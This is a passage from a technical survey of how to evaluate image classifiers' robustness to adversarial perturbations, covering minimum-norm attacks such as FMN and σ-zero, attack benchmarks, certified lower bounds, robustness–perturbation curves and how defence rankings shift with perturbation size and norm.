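Decoupling direction and norm (DDN) handles the size and direction of the change separately. It sets a size limit ε, looks for a change of that size that makes the classifier confidently wrong, then lowers the limit if it finds one and raises it if it doesn't. DDN works only for ℓ2, because it always rescales the change to size exactly ε, which hinders the search under other norms. Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, alternating between updating the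 change and updating the size limit.

The first sets the limit. If the search has not found any mistake yet, it jumps to where a flat boundary would be:

ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ + L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖_q.

Here q is the partner of p in the distance formula for linear classifiers. If the search has found a mistake before but the current point is classified correctly, the limit is probably just too low, and it rises slightly:

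ε ← ε·(1 + γ).

If the current point is misclassified, the search stores δ if it is the smallest successful change so far, which it calls δ*, and lowers the limit:

ε ← min( ε·(1 − γ), ‖δ*‖ₚ ).

The second update moves the change itself. It takes a step of length α that lowers the margin,

δ ← δ − α·∇L / ‖∇L‖₂,

and then brings δ back within the limit and x + δ back into the valid range. Under ℓ2, bringing δ back means shrinking it to length ε. Under ℓ∞ it means cutting every entry to at most ε, and under ℓ0 keeping only the ε largest entries. ℓ1 needs a longer calculation.

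Both γ and α shrink as the search goes on. At step k of K,

γₖ = γ_K + ½·(γ₀ − γ_K)·(1 + cos(πk/K)),

so the early swings are wide and the late ones tiny.

The circle with the logarithmic score shows how this corrects DeepFool's overshoot. The first limit is again 1.39, and the point at that distance is misclassified. If γ stayed at 0.05 and each step reached the limit, the limit would then fall by 5% per step, to 1.02 after six steps and 0.97 after seven. At 0.97 the point is outside the circle again, so the limit rises by 5% to 1.02. If γ shrinks instead, the limit moves above and below 1 by smaller and smaller amounts.

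On a hardened CIFAR-10 network with about 1,000 queries per image, FMN's median ℓ1 change was 3.04, compared with 4.79 for FAB. The ℓ2 medians were much closer, at 0.61 for FMN and 0.66 for FAB. These figures use each method's best settings for each image. When Pintor and colleagues used the same settings for all images, FAB's median ℓ1 change on the hardened digit network rose from 3.08 to 225.7, and FMN's from 2.95 to 4.18. A distance found with one set of default settings could therefore mostly reflect those settings. FMN was less sensitive to its settings, but it sometimes lagged on hardened networks, where the gradient near the original input may be noisy or almost flat.

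### Counting changed features

A search under ℓ0 cannot use the gradient of the size, because lowering a change from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count of changed features the same. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth version,

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A feature that changes by 0.3 counts as 0.99, one that changes by 0.01 counts as 0.09, and an unchanged one counts as 0. The search minimises the average of these values over all features, plus a loss that is 0 when the classifier is wrong and at least 1 when it is right. Because the average never exceeds 1, an input the classifier gets wrong never scores higher than one it gets right, so the method needs no weight like Carlini and Wagner's c to balance the two terms.

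The smooth count tends to leave many tiny changes in place, so after each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. σ-zero raises it a little while the classifier is wrong and lowers it while the classifier is right, much as FMN adjusts its size limit.

On a CIFAR-10 network hardened against ℓ1 attacks, σ-zero changed a median of 32 of a picture's 3,072 values to flip the decision, and FMN changed 52. An older method, which starts from a picture the network already gets wrong and follows the boundary towards the original, changed 34. But it took 5.3 seconds per picture, compared with 0.4 for σ-zero, and on one network for larger photographs it took 205 seconds, compared with 2.8.

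### Searching with outputs alone

All these searches need the gradient. A tester who can only submit inputs has to start from other information, such as an input that the classifier already gets wrong. In the circle example, suppose the tester knows that (0, 0.5) is inside. Halving the segment between it and (2, 0) ten times locates the boundary on that segment to within 0.002, at a distance of 1.07 from (2, 0). To find a closer point on the boundary, the tester can make small random changes around the crossing point, see which of them keep the wrong label, use the results to choose which way to move along the boundary, and halve again. Each round takes many queries, and the number needed to learn the boundary's direction grows with the number of features.

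Random search works better when the output includes scores. Sparse-RS tries random sets of features with random new values and keeps those that lower the margin. Cinà, Villani and colleagues compared it with σ-zero, allowing each 2,000 queries per picture. On one hardened CIFAR-10 network, Sparse-RS flipped 72.5% of pictures with at most 24 changed values, compared with 77.1% for σ-zero and 38.2% for an ℓ0 version of PGD that uses gradients. On the network hardened against ℓ1 attacks, it flipped 63.3% with 100 changed values, compared with 98.5% for σ-zero. Random search is worth running beside the other methods, but its failure to find a small change is weak evidence that none exists.

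### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

A tester who already has a fixed-budget attack such as PGD can look for the minimum by binary search over ε, trying a smaller value when the attack succeeds and a larger one when it fails. Locating a distance between 0 and 32/255 to within a quarter of 1/255 takes seven runs. At 100 steps per run, with one forward and one backward pass per step, that makes 1,400 queries. A single 500-step run of a minimum-norm attack uses 1,000 queries and gives the robust accuracy at every ε. In Croce and Hein's tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 restarts for each attack, PGD took 31,900 seconds for five values of ε, and the minimum-norm attack FAB took 12,093. They acknowledge that the PGD time would fall if later runs skipped the images that a smaller ε had already flipped.

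The more serious problem with halving is that it assumes that if the attack fails at one size, no smaller change will work either. Networks with catastrophic overfitting break this assumption because they can resist a full-size step but be fooled by a smaller one. The tester would then try larger sizes and miss the smaller change. Any successful attack still gives a valid upper bound on the smallest change, so the tester should also run the attack at a few small sizes, whatever happened at the large ones.

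Fixed-budget attacks look for the most confident mistake within ε, which suits an adversary who doesn't know the boundary exactly. Pintor and colleagues also attribute part of PGD's popularity to how easily testers can adapt it to a new defence.

Whichever method the tester picks, the software may overshoot the smallest change that flips the label. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that the PGD attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular package, kept going after the label had changed and used the whole of ε. They got much tighter results by running PGD one small step at a time and stopping at the first wrong label. Many other packages return the last point the search visited, which may not be the smallest change that worked.

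### Judging one search against many

Since nobody knows the true distances, a tester can only judge a search by comparing it with others. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They wrapped each network in code that counts queries, stops the attack at the query limit and keeps the best change found. They also found five programming errors in the attacks' code.

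For each input, *AttackBench* takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found. The robustness–perturbation curve built from these distances is the best estimate the pool can give. An attack scores well if its own curve lies close to this one. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the pool's curve, ρ(0) the accuracy on unaltered inputs, and ε₀ the size at which the pool's curve reaches zero. The score, which later work calls the Attack Optimality Index, is

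(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. It is 1 if the attack matches the pool everywhere, and 0 if the attack flips nothing within ε₀.

The areas are easier to compute than they look. The area under a curve up to ε₀ is just the average distance over all inputs, if one counts inputs that were wrong from the start as 0 and anything above ε₀ as ε₀. Suppose two invented searches report these distances for four inputs, all of them classified correctly at first:

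| Input | Search A | Search B | Best of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Here ε₀ is 4. The averages are 2.5 for A (with its 6 counted as 4), 2.75 for B and 2.375 for the pool. The index is (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.375) = 0.92 for A and 0.77 for B.

Adding a third search that flips input 4 with a change of 2.5 would lower ε₀ to 3 and A's index to 0.75, although A has not changed. An index near 1 therefore means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If all the attacks in the pool share a weakness, they can all score well and still miss much smaller changes.

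The index also doesn't show how attacks complement each other. In the example, neither A nor B alone matches the pool's result, but running both and keeping the smaller distance for each input matches it exactly.

### AutoAttack and the 2026 ensembles

AutoAttack, the usual standard for testing hardened image networks, already combines attacks in this way, but at one fixed ε. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, then FAB, then Square, a random search that needs only the network's scores. Each attack runs on the inputs the earlier ones failed to flip. AutoAttack reports the robust accuracy at that ε but does not estimate how much a stronger attack could lower it.

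Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that give the whole curve and come with an index. The seven attacks in their pool include FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero and a version of AutoAttack's PGD with an adaptive size limit like FMN's. Each can target particular wrong classes, and all except ALMA and DDN can restart from random points. They tested 30 hardened networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet's larger photographs, using 1,000 images for each.

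To choose an ensemble, Scionis and colleagues start with no attacks and repeatedly make the addition that raises the average index most per query. They stop at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with a small one and continue the same run later. They chose the attacks on 17 of the networks and kept the other 13 for testing. The average index on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choices do not seem to depend much on the particular networks.

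The split of the 12,000 queries among attacks varies a lot by norm. Under ℓ0, σ-zero gets 8,500. Under ℓ1, the adapted PGD gets 9,000. Under ℓ2, PDGD gets about half, and ALMA and the adapted PGD share the rest. Under ℓ∞, the adapted PGD gets 7,500, PDPGD (a close relative of PDGD) gets 3,500, and FMN gets 1,000. DDN gets none under any norm.

The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. For CIFAR-10, the standard ε is 12 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. For ImageNet, it is 40, 3 and 4/255, respectively.

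| Norm | Average index, ensemble | Average index, AutoAttack | Ensemble at least as good on the index | Ensemble at least as strong at the standard ε | Average lead at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | Ensemble, 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Ensemble, 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 99.2% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack, 0.2 points |

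The ensemble improves on AutoAttack most clearly under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the ensemble 15.5%. Even with 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ε on all 13 networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006. Under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack stays slightly ahead at the standard ε. It leads by 0.2 points on average and by at most 0.9 points on a test network, with the ensemble using more queries. A tester who only wants the ℓ∞ robust accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to switch to the ensemble.

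The index comparison is slightly more favorable to the ensembles because the pool that defines the best curve consists of the attacks Scionis and colleagues built them from and excludes AutoAttack. AutoAttack also doesn't produce a curve, so the researchers ran it at ten perturbation sizes and drew straight lines between the results. The comparison at the standard ε avoids both problems. Under ℓ0 there is no AutoAttack result, and the ensemble's index of 98.1% to 99.8% on the test networks shows only that it comes close to the best curve from its own pool.

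All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles do not faithfully test defences that hide the gradient or contain steps without one. Square, the random search in AutoAttack, still works on such defences, so a random search is worth running as well. Scionis and colleagues also rank the 30 networks by their whole curves, which the next section discusses.

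### Bounds from below

More searching can only lower the upper bound on the size of the smallest change that flips the decision. To show that no smaller change exists, a tester needs a proof, called a certificate, that the decision stays the same for every change up to some size. That size is a lower bound on the smallest change that flips the decision.

A small network shows how such proofs work and why the distance they prove is often smaller than the true one. It has two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its score is h₁ + h₂ − 1, and a positive score counts as correct. At the input (2, 1) the score is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The simplest method computes a range for every quantity. If each feature can change by at most 1, then x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3. So h₁ is at least 1, h₂ is at least 0, and the score cannot fall below 0. This proves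 that the ℓ∞ distance is at least 1.

The true distance is 1.5. The range method underestimates it by a third because it takes the worst case for each unit separately. It lets x₂ be low when computing h₁ and high when computing h₂, which no single input can do.

An exact method avoids this by going through the combinations of active and inactive units. The network is linear within each combination, so the nearest input there that gets a wrong decision is easy to compute. Two units give four combinations, and the smallest of the four distances is 1.5. A hundred units that could each be active or inactive give about 10³⁰ combinations. Practical programs can rule out many of them at once, but they still can't handle large networks trained in the ordinary way.

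Another kind of lower bound uses the score's maximum steepness. On the circle with the squared score, the input (2, 0) has a score of 3. Within 0.58 of it, the gradient's length never exceeds 5.16, so the score cannot reach zero in less than 3/5.16, or 0.58. The true distance is 1. For a large network, finding the steepest spot is hard. The CLEVER score samples points around the input, records the steepest gradient in each batch and estimates the maximum from the distribution of those records. Siedel and colleagues paired it with their attack to bracket the distance. CLEVER fell short of their expectations, and they stress that it is a statistical estimate without a guarantee. If the samples miss a steep spot, the estimated lower bound can exceed the true distance.

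Some defences build the guarantee into the classifier. In randomised smoothing, a network classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added, and the classifier returns the majority class. If that class would get a share p of all possible votes, no ℓ2 change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ used earlier. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the network alone, and it holds only with a stated confidence because the tester must estimate p from a finite number of copies.

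### Reporting the gap

The tester should report both bounds for the same inputs, classifier and norm. Suppose that among 1,000 inputs, an attack finds wrong decisions within ε for 380, including any that were wrong from the start, and a certificate proves that the decisions for 450 others are correct everywhere within ε. The true robust accuracy at ε is then between 45% and 62%. The report should also give the number of undecided inputs, here 170.

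Leaving out inputs on which the search found no flip makes the average distance too low, because those inputs are probably among the most robust. Entering the largest size tried as their distance also makes the average too low. Pintor and colleagues record these distances as infinite and report the median, which stays meaningful as long as the search succeeds on more than half the inputs. The tester should also state the number of failures, the largest size tried and the number of queries, since more queries might have succeeded on some of those inputs.

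Two upper bounds alone cannot show which of two classifiers is more robust. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence after 4,000 queries if its curve already lies below the 12,000-query curve of an established one, because further queries can only lower it. This saves effort, and the new defence would lose under their benchmark anyway. But the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it. Proving that the established defence is more robust would require a certified curve for it that lies above the new defence's attack curve.

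When the gap is wide, the attack may be weak or the proof may be loose. If the network is small enough, a tester can find out which by running an exact method on a few undecided inputs. If the exact distances are close to the attack's, the proof is loose, and the attack's curve is probably a fair estimate for the other inputs.

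## Sweeping the size of the change

A search for minimal perturbations gives a distance for each input. From these distances, the tester can calculate the classifier's robust accuracy at any size limit ε without choosing a limit in advance. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

Testers swept the size of changes before the resulting curve had a standard name. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes a designer choosing between two linear spam filters. A simulated spammer may add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each email, and the designer repeats the test with higher limits. The spammer again does best by starting with the words with the largest absolute weights, adding or disguising each one according to the sign of its weight. The best twenty changes include the best ten, so a single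 pass through the words shows how many changes each email needs to get past the filter.

### The formula

Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest successful change that the search found for input i, and let n be the number of inputs. The curve is

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / n.

An input that the classifier gets wrong from the start has distance 0 and never counts, so ρ(0) is ordinary accuracy.

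The curve never rises as ε grows. An input that counts at ε = 0.5 needs a change larger than 0.5 to flip its decision, so it also counts at ε = 0.4. With 1,000 inputs, the curve falls in steps, dropping 0.1 percentage points at each input's distance.

The search can miss smaller changes that flip a decision, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* and Risse and colleagues plot the share of wrong decisions instead, which turns the graph upside down.

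### Two ways to draw it

With a minimum-norm attack, the tester runs the search once per input, sorts the distances and reads off the curve. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the tester chooses a grid of sizes and runs the attack at each one. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) instead used fixed-budget attacks to look for the smallest successful ε for each input, repeatedly halving the search range. This search carries the risk described in the previous section.

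Running a separate search at each size can produce an accuracy curve that rises as the allowed change grows, because a search may fail where one at a smaller size succeeded. Suppose PGD flips 300 of 1,000 inputs at 4/255 and only 290 at 8/255. The 300 smaller changes are also allowed at 8/255, so at least 300 inputs can be flipped there, and more if the second run flipped any that the first one missed. The tester should therefore count an input as flipped at the smallest size that worked and at every larger size.

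Recording the smallest distance that flips each input also helps when the tester tries several attacks or settings. Šircelj and Skočaj, in *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, run attacks with many different settings, plot the results and take the lower edge of the points as the worst case. This edge can overstate the classifier's worst-case accuracy. If two attacks each leave 60% of the inputs correct at some ε but flip entirely different inputs, the lower edge is at 60%, although only 20% of the inputs stay correct under both attacks. Keeping the smallest distance found for each input across all the attacks avoids this problem.

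### What to decide before the first run

The inputs should be new to the classifier, and every classifier in a comparison should get the same ones. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), an early study that measured robustness by the average distance, computed that average on the training points, where a classifier may do better than on new data. In a security task, the choice of inputs also depends on who manipulates them. Spammers alter spam, so the curve for a spam filter should cover only spam, and the share of legitimate emails that the filter blocks should be reported separately.

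The next decision is how to treat inputs that the classifier gets wrong at ε = 0. Leaving them in, with distance 0, makes the curve show how often the classifier is right. Leaving them out makes it show how much of its accuracy the classifier keeps. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) does this by dividing by the accuracy at the smallest size. Its score for sizes from ε₀ to ε₁ is

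R = (average of ρ over the range) / ρ(ε₀) − 1,

which is 0 if accuracy never drops and close to −1 if it collapses at once. Suppose one classifier is right on 60% of inputs at every size in the range, while another falls in a straight line from 95% to 65%. The first scores 0. The second averages 80% and scores 80/95 − 1, or −0.16, although it is right more often at every size. The score is useful for asking what a perturbation costs, but it should not decide which classifier to use.

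The range should normally run until accuracy reaches zero, because the area under the curve depends on the curve's whole length. That point varies a great deal between classifiers. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* looked for sizes at which attacks succeed only some of the time. It used ℓ1 sizes of 2 and 4 for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, and 4 and 12 for two hardened ones. It went up to 255 for a hardened network on the larger ImageNet photographs. A comparison needs one range for all the classifiers, so the range has to be long enough for the most robust one.

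Some changes in such a range may be too large to reveal faults, because people no longer see the original class. Risse and colleagues suggest measuring the smallest distance between two examples of different classes as a rough check that needs no human judges. Under ℓ∞ they found 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They argue that beyond this distance every classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness. The conflict starts at half this distance, about 9/255 for the traffic signs, because a change of that size can turn either example into the picture midway between them, which can have only one label. The check gives only an upper limit on the size of change worth testing, since a person may relabel an altered picture long before it matches another picture in the data.

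A minimum-norm attack needs no grid of sizes. For a fixed-budget attack, the grid should be finest where accuracy falls fastest, and the tester can find that region with a quick first search. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten sizes, the standard one and nine taken from percentiles of the distances their own attacks had found for the same network.

The grid also needs points just beyond the size used in training. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained against changes of size 0.1 classified 72.98% of 10,000 test inputs correctly under PGD at that size, but only 8.35% at size 0.2. For two of the networks that Risse and colleagues tested, the curve bends at about the training size, which could mean that training pushed the boundary only just past that size.

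### Sampling error

A curve from a limited number of inputs is an estimate. If the inputs are a random sample, the 95% margin of error at one size is about

±1.96 · √(ρ(1 − ρ) / n).

With 1,000 inputs, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 points when robust accuracy is 50% and ±1.9 points when it is 10%. With 10,000 inputs, the margin at 50% is ±1 point. Neighbouring points on a curve come from the same inputs, so a sample that happens to be easy tends to raise a whole stretch of the curve, and the curve can look smooth even when its estimates are imprecise.

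Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs is more precise than testing them on separate samples, because only the inputs on which they differ matter. Suppose that at some ε, one classifier is right on 520 of 1,000 inputs and the other on 500. If each had its own random sample, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be ±4.4 points. If both were tested on the same inputs, with only the first right on 60 and only the second right on 40, it would be ±2 points.

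In *RobustBench*, a benchmark discussed below, robust accuracy varied widely across the ten CIFAR-10 classes and was especially low for deer under ℓ∞. A single curve for all classes doesn't show this variation. Separate curves do, but they have wider margins of error, since 1,000 inputs leave only about 100 per class, for a margin of nearly ±10 points. None of these margins accounts for a weak search, which makes the curve too high however many inputs the tester uses.

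### Two models and five summaries

Take two invented models tested on ten inputs each. The distances, in order of size, are:

- Model A: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5
- Model B: 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8

Ten inputs are far too few for a real test, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Counting the distances above each ε gives the two curves:

| ε | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 |
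|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at 0.7, where three of B's inputs flip at once. Common ways to reduce each curve to one number disagree about which model is better:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 40% | **60%** |
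| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | **20%** | 0% |
| Median distance | 0.45 | **0.6** |
| Area under the whole curve | **0.56** | 0.55 |
| Area up to ε = 0.8 | 0.44 | **0.55** |

Robust accuracy at size 0.5 doesn't show that B collapses at slightly larger sizes, and at size 1 it doesn't show that A fails on 40% of the inputs at size 0.2, where B fails on 10%. The median distance is the size at which half the inputs have flipped, so it doesn't depend on how far away the rest are. If A's last two distances were 15 and 20 instead of 1.2 and 1.5, its median would still be 0.45.

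The area under the whole curve is the average distance. A leads because of three inputs with distances of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, which add up to 3.6 of its total of 5.6. An adversary has no reason to attack those three if easier inputs will do. Measuring the area only up to 0.8, perhaps because people can no longer recognise inputs changed by more than that, puts B clearly ahead.

Such disagreements also occur with real networks. Dong and colleagues used an attack much like PGD to test two hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers. One adds random noise inside the network and averages several answers, and the other was trained using a method with a mathematical guarantee. The noisy network had the larger median ℓ∞ distance, 0.018 against 0.016. At 8/255, or 0.031, however, it classified only 23.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 34.3% for the other network. The noisy network starts at 86.1% accuracy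 on unaltered pictures and falls steeply as the changes grow, while the other starts at 66.3% and falls more slowly.

### Rankings that change with the size

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single size, five at a few sizes, and five considered the whole range. To see what a single size can conceal, they tested five published CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞. The table gives robust accuracy, converted from the error rates in their paper:

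| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | **62%** | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | **43%** | **27%** |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training goes from first place to last among the four hardened networks. The networks were small, and the PGD attack used a software package's default settings, so a stronger attack might lower some of the curves. Still, the second method in this group leads adversarial training by 19 points at 8/255, which is a large gap.

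They also prove that curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier does better at every size on the first list and the other does better at every size on the second. The construction places the points along a line, with class 0 on the left, class 1 on the right, and a wide gap between them. One classifier puts its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge. At the sizes in question, only class 0 points are close enough to flip for the first classifier, and only class 1 points for the second. The positions of the class 0 points therefore determine the first classifier's curve at those sizes, and the positions of the class 1 points determine the second's.

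A crossing matters only if it happens at sizes that an adversary might use. Dong and colleagues compared two versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES did better at ε = 0.05, and the older version did better at 0.15. But at 0.15, or about 38/255, many altered pictures may no longer show their original class, so this crossing is a weak reason to prefer the older version.

Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more networks. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten sizes of change. Under ℓ2, 17 of them changed rank by at least five places across those sizes. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences changed rank by at least two places.

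Some of this movement is probably noise, because all the curves approach zero near the end of the range, where a handful of inputs can move a network several places in the ranking. But one reversal is hard to dismiss as noise. At the standard ℓ2 size of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes scored 70.3%, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together scored 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger size, and the network trained against all three has slightly more area under its curve.

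### Rankings that change with the norm

Changing the norm can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, even linear ones. The spam filter from the first section has weights 3 and 4. Suppose a rival has weights 5 and 0, so it looks only at sales words, and two emails lie at ℓ2 distances of 1.4 and 2.1 from the first filter's boundary and 1.2 and 1.8 from the rival's. Under ℓ2, the first filter is ahead at every size of change where the two differ. Under ℓ∞, its distances shrink to 1 and 1.5, because the ℓ∞ distance divides by the sum of the weights, 7, while the ℓ2 distance divides by their length, 5. The rival's distances stay the same, because the sum and length of its weights are both 5, so the rival is now ahead.

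Changing the norm rescales the distances by a factor that differs between linear classifiers. Two curves may therefore cross under one norm but not another, as Risse and colleagues show with an example.

With neural networks, the differences between norms are much larger. The table gives the places of five defences among the 20 that Scionis and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, ranked by the area under the whole curve:

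| Norm in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | **1** |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | **1** | 12 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | **1** | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ0 | **1** | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The best defence under ℓ∞ falls to the bottom half under every other norm. Training against three norms at once helps with ℓ0 and ℓ1 but leaves the network 15th under ℓ∞. Rankings on ImageNet vary less between norms. All ten defences there were trained against ℓ∞, and the same three are among the top four under every norm. Since a ranking may or may not carry over to another norm, a tester has to measure robustness under each norm that an adversary might use.

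### The Defense Optimality Index

Average distances are hard to interpret alone, since an average of 0.56 may be good for one kind of data and bad for another. The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues compares each defence with the best that a pool of defences achieves. For each input, it takes the largest distance that any defence in the pool has. These distances describe an imaginary defence that is as good as the best real one on every input, and their curve is the defence frontier. The index is

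(area under the defence's curve) / (area under the frontier).

An index of 1 means that no other defence in the pool does better on any input.

Suppose the ten inputs of models A and B are listed in the same order for both. The frontier takes the larger of the two models' distances on each input, which gives 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, with an average of 0.69. The index is 0.56/0.69 = 0.81 for A and 0.55/0.69 = 0.80 for B. If we add a third model that misclassifies the first nine inputs but resists changes of up to 3 on the last one, the frontier's average rises to 0.84. The index then falls to 0.67 for A and 0.65 for B, although neither model has changed.

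Adding a defence to the comparison can never change the order of A and B, because both scores have the same denominator. For one norm and one set of inputs, the index therefore ranks defences exactly as their average distances do. As Scionis and colleagues say, this ranking needs no reference size, but the area still gives equal weight to every part of the range, including sizes that no adversary would use or at which people no longer see the original class. The index puts A ahead of B, although B is right more often at every size from 0.1 up to 0.7. A tester who knows the largest plausible size can compute the area only up to that size.

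The index shows how much the defences differ in the inputs they protect. The best defence on CIFAR-10 reaches 87.7% under ℓ∞ but only 72.2% under ℓ0, so under ℓ0 other defences withstand larger changes on many inputs. Ranking defences by robust accuracy at the standard size gives a different order. The ℓ∞ leader on the index is 3.9 points ahead of the next defence, but it is only third at 8/255, where its robust accuracy is 66.7% and the best is 67.9%.

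Very small differences in the index mean little, such as the one between the second and third defences under ℓ∞, which score 83.8% and 83.7% on 1,000 pictures. More queries can raise or lower a score, because a stronger search lowers both the defence's own curve and the frontier. Under ℓ0, one defence rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the queries tripled, while another fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the defences ranked in the same order at all three query limits.

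### Stopping early

A tester can reject a new defence after a short search if the defence's curve already lies below that of an established one. Scionis and colleagues illustrate this with the defence trained against three norms, whose 4,000-query curve was below the ℓ∞ leader's 12,000-query curve at every size. If the curves touch or cross, the tester has to continue the run. The rule would never reject model A or model B in favour of the other, because each is ahead at some sizes.

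Scionis and colleagues also allow rejecting the new defence when its area is already much smaller. This test is looser, because a defence with less area may still be better at the sizes of change the tester cares about.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) suggests another way to save effort when there are many models to test. It measures drift, the part of an input's loss of margin that changes with the number of attack steps. Among 42 pretrained image networks, those with a high median drift in a short attack tended to be the ones whose results collapsed in a longer attack. The tester can run the longer attacks on these networks first.

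### The case for one standard size

Despite these problems, the best-known rankings use a single size. In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up public leaderboards that test defences with AutoAttack at standard sizes, such as 8/255 under ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10. By 2021 the leaderboards held more than 120 evaluations.

The main argument for a standard is that it makes results comparable. Before it, researchers chose the attacks used to test their own defences, and Croce and colleagues found that several defences had far lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than originally reported at the same size. A fixed size also stops researchers from choosing the size that favours their defence, which the theorem about crossing curves shows is a real danger. It also treats defences fairly, because each faces roughly the kind and size of change it was built to resist. Croce and colleagues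 repeat a criticism that an earlier benchmark used excessively large changes, and norms that the defences were not trained for.

A full curve also prevents researchers from choosing a favourable size, without tying the result to one point. A single standard size encourages designers to train for that size, and a network whose accuracy collapses just above 8/255 would rank no lower on the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues justify the standard sizes by saying that they come from the literature and keep the true label the same, but a human check by Bartoldson and colleagues found that the true label had changed for hundreds of CIFAR-10 pictures.

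Croce and colleagues call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for safety, and warn that a good score on the leaderboard does not guarantee that a defence will be safe in a real deployment.

The argument that a sweep takes too much computation has weakened since 2021. On the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 queries per picture under ℓ∞ to produce one point, while their smallest ensemble needed 4,000 to produce a whole curve. A tester who also wants a figure comparable with the leaderboard can run AutoAttack at 8/255 and mark the result on the curve.

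## Sweeping the direction of the change

A robustness–perturbation curve shows a classifier's accuracy at each perturbation size when every input is changed in the most harmful direction the search found for it. Other directions can give very different results at the same size, so a size means little unless the tester also states the direction.

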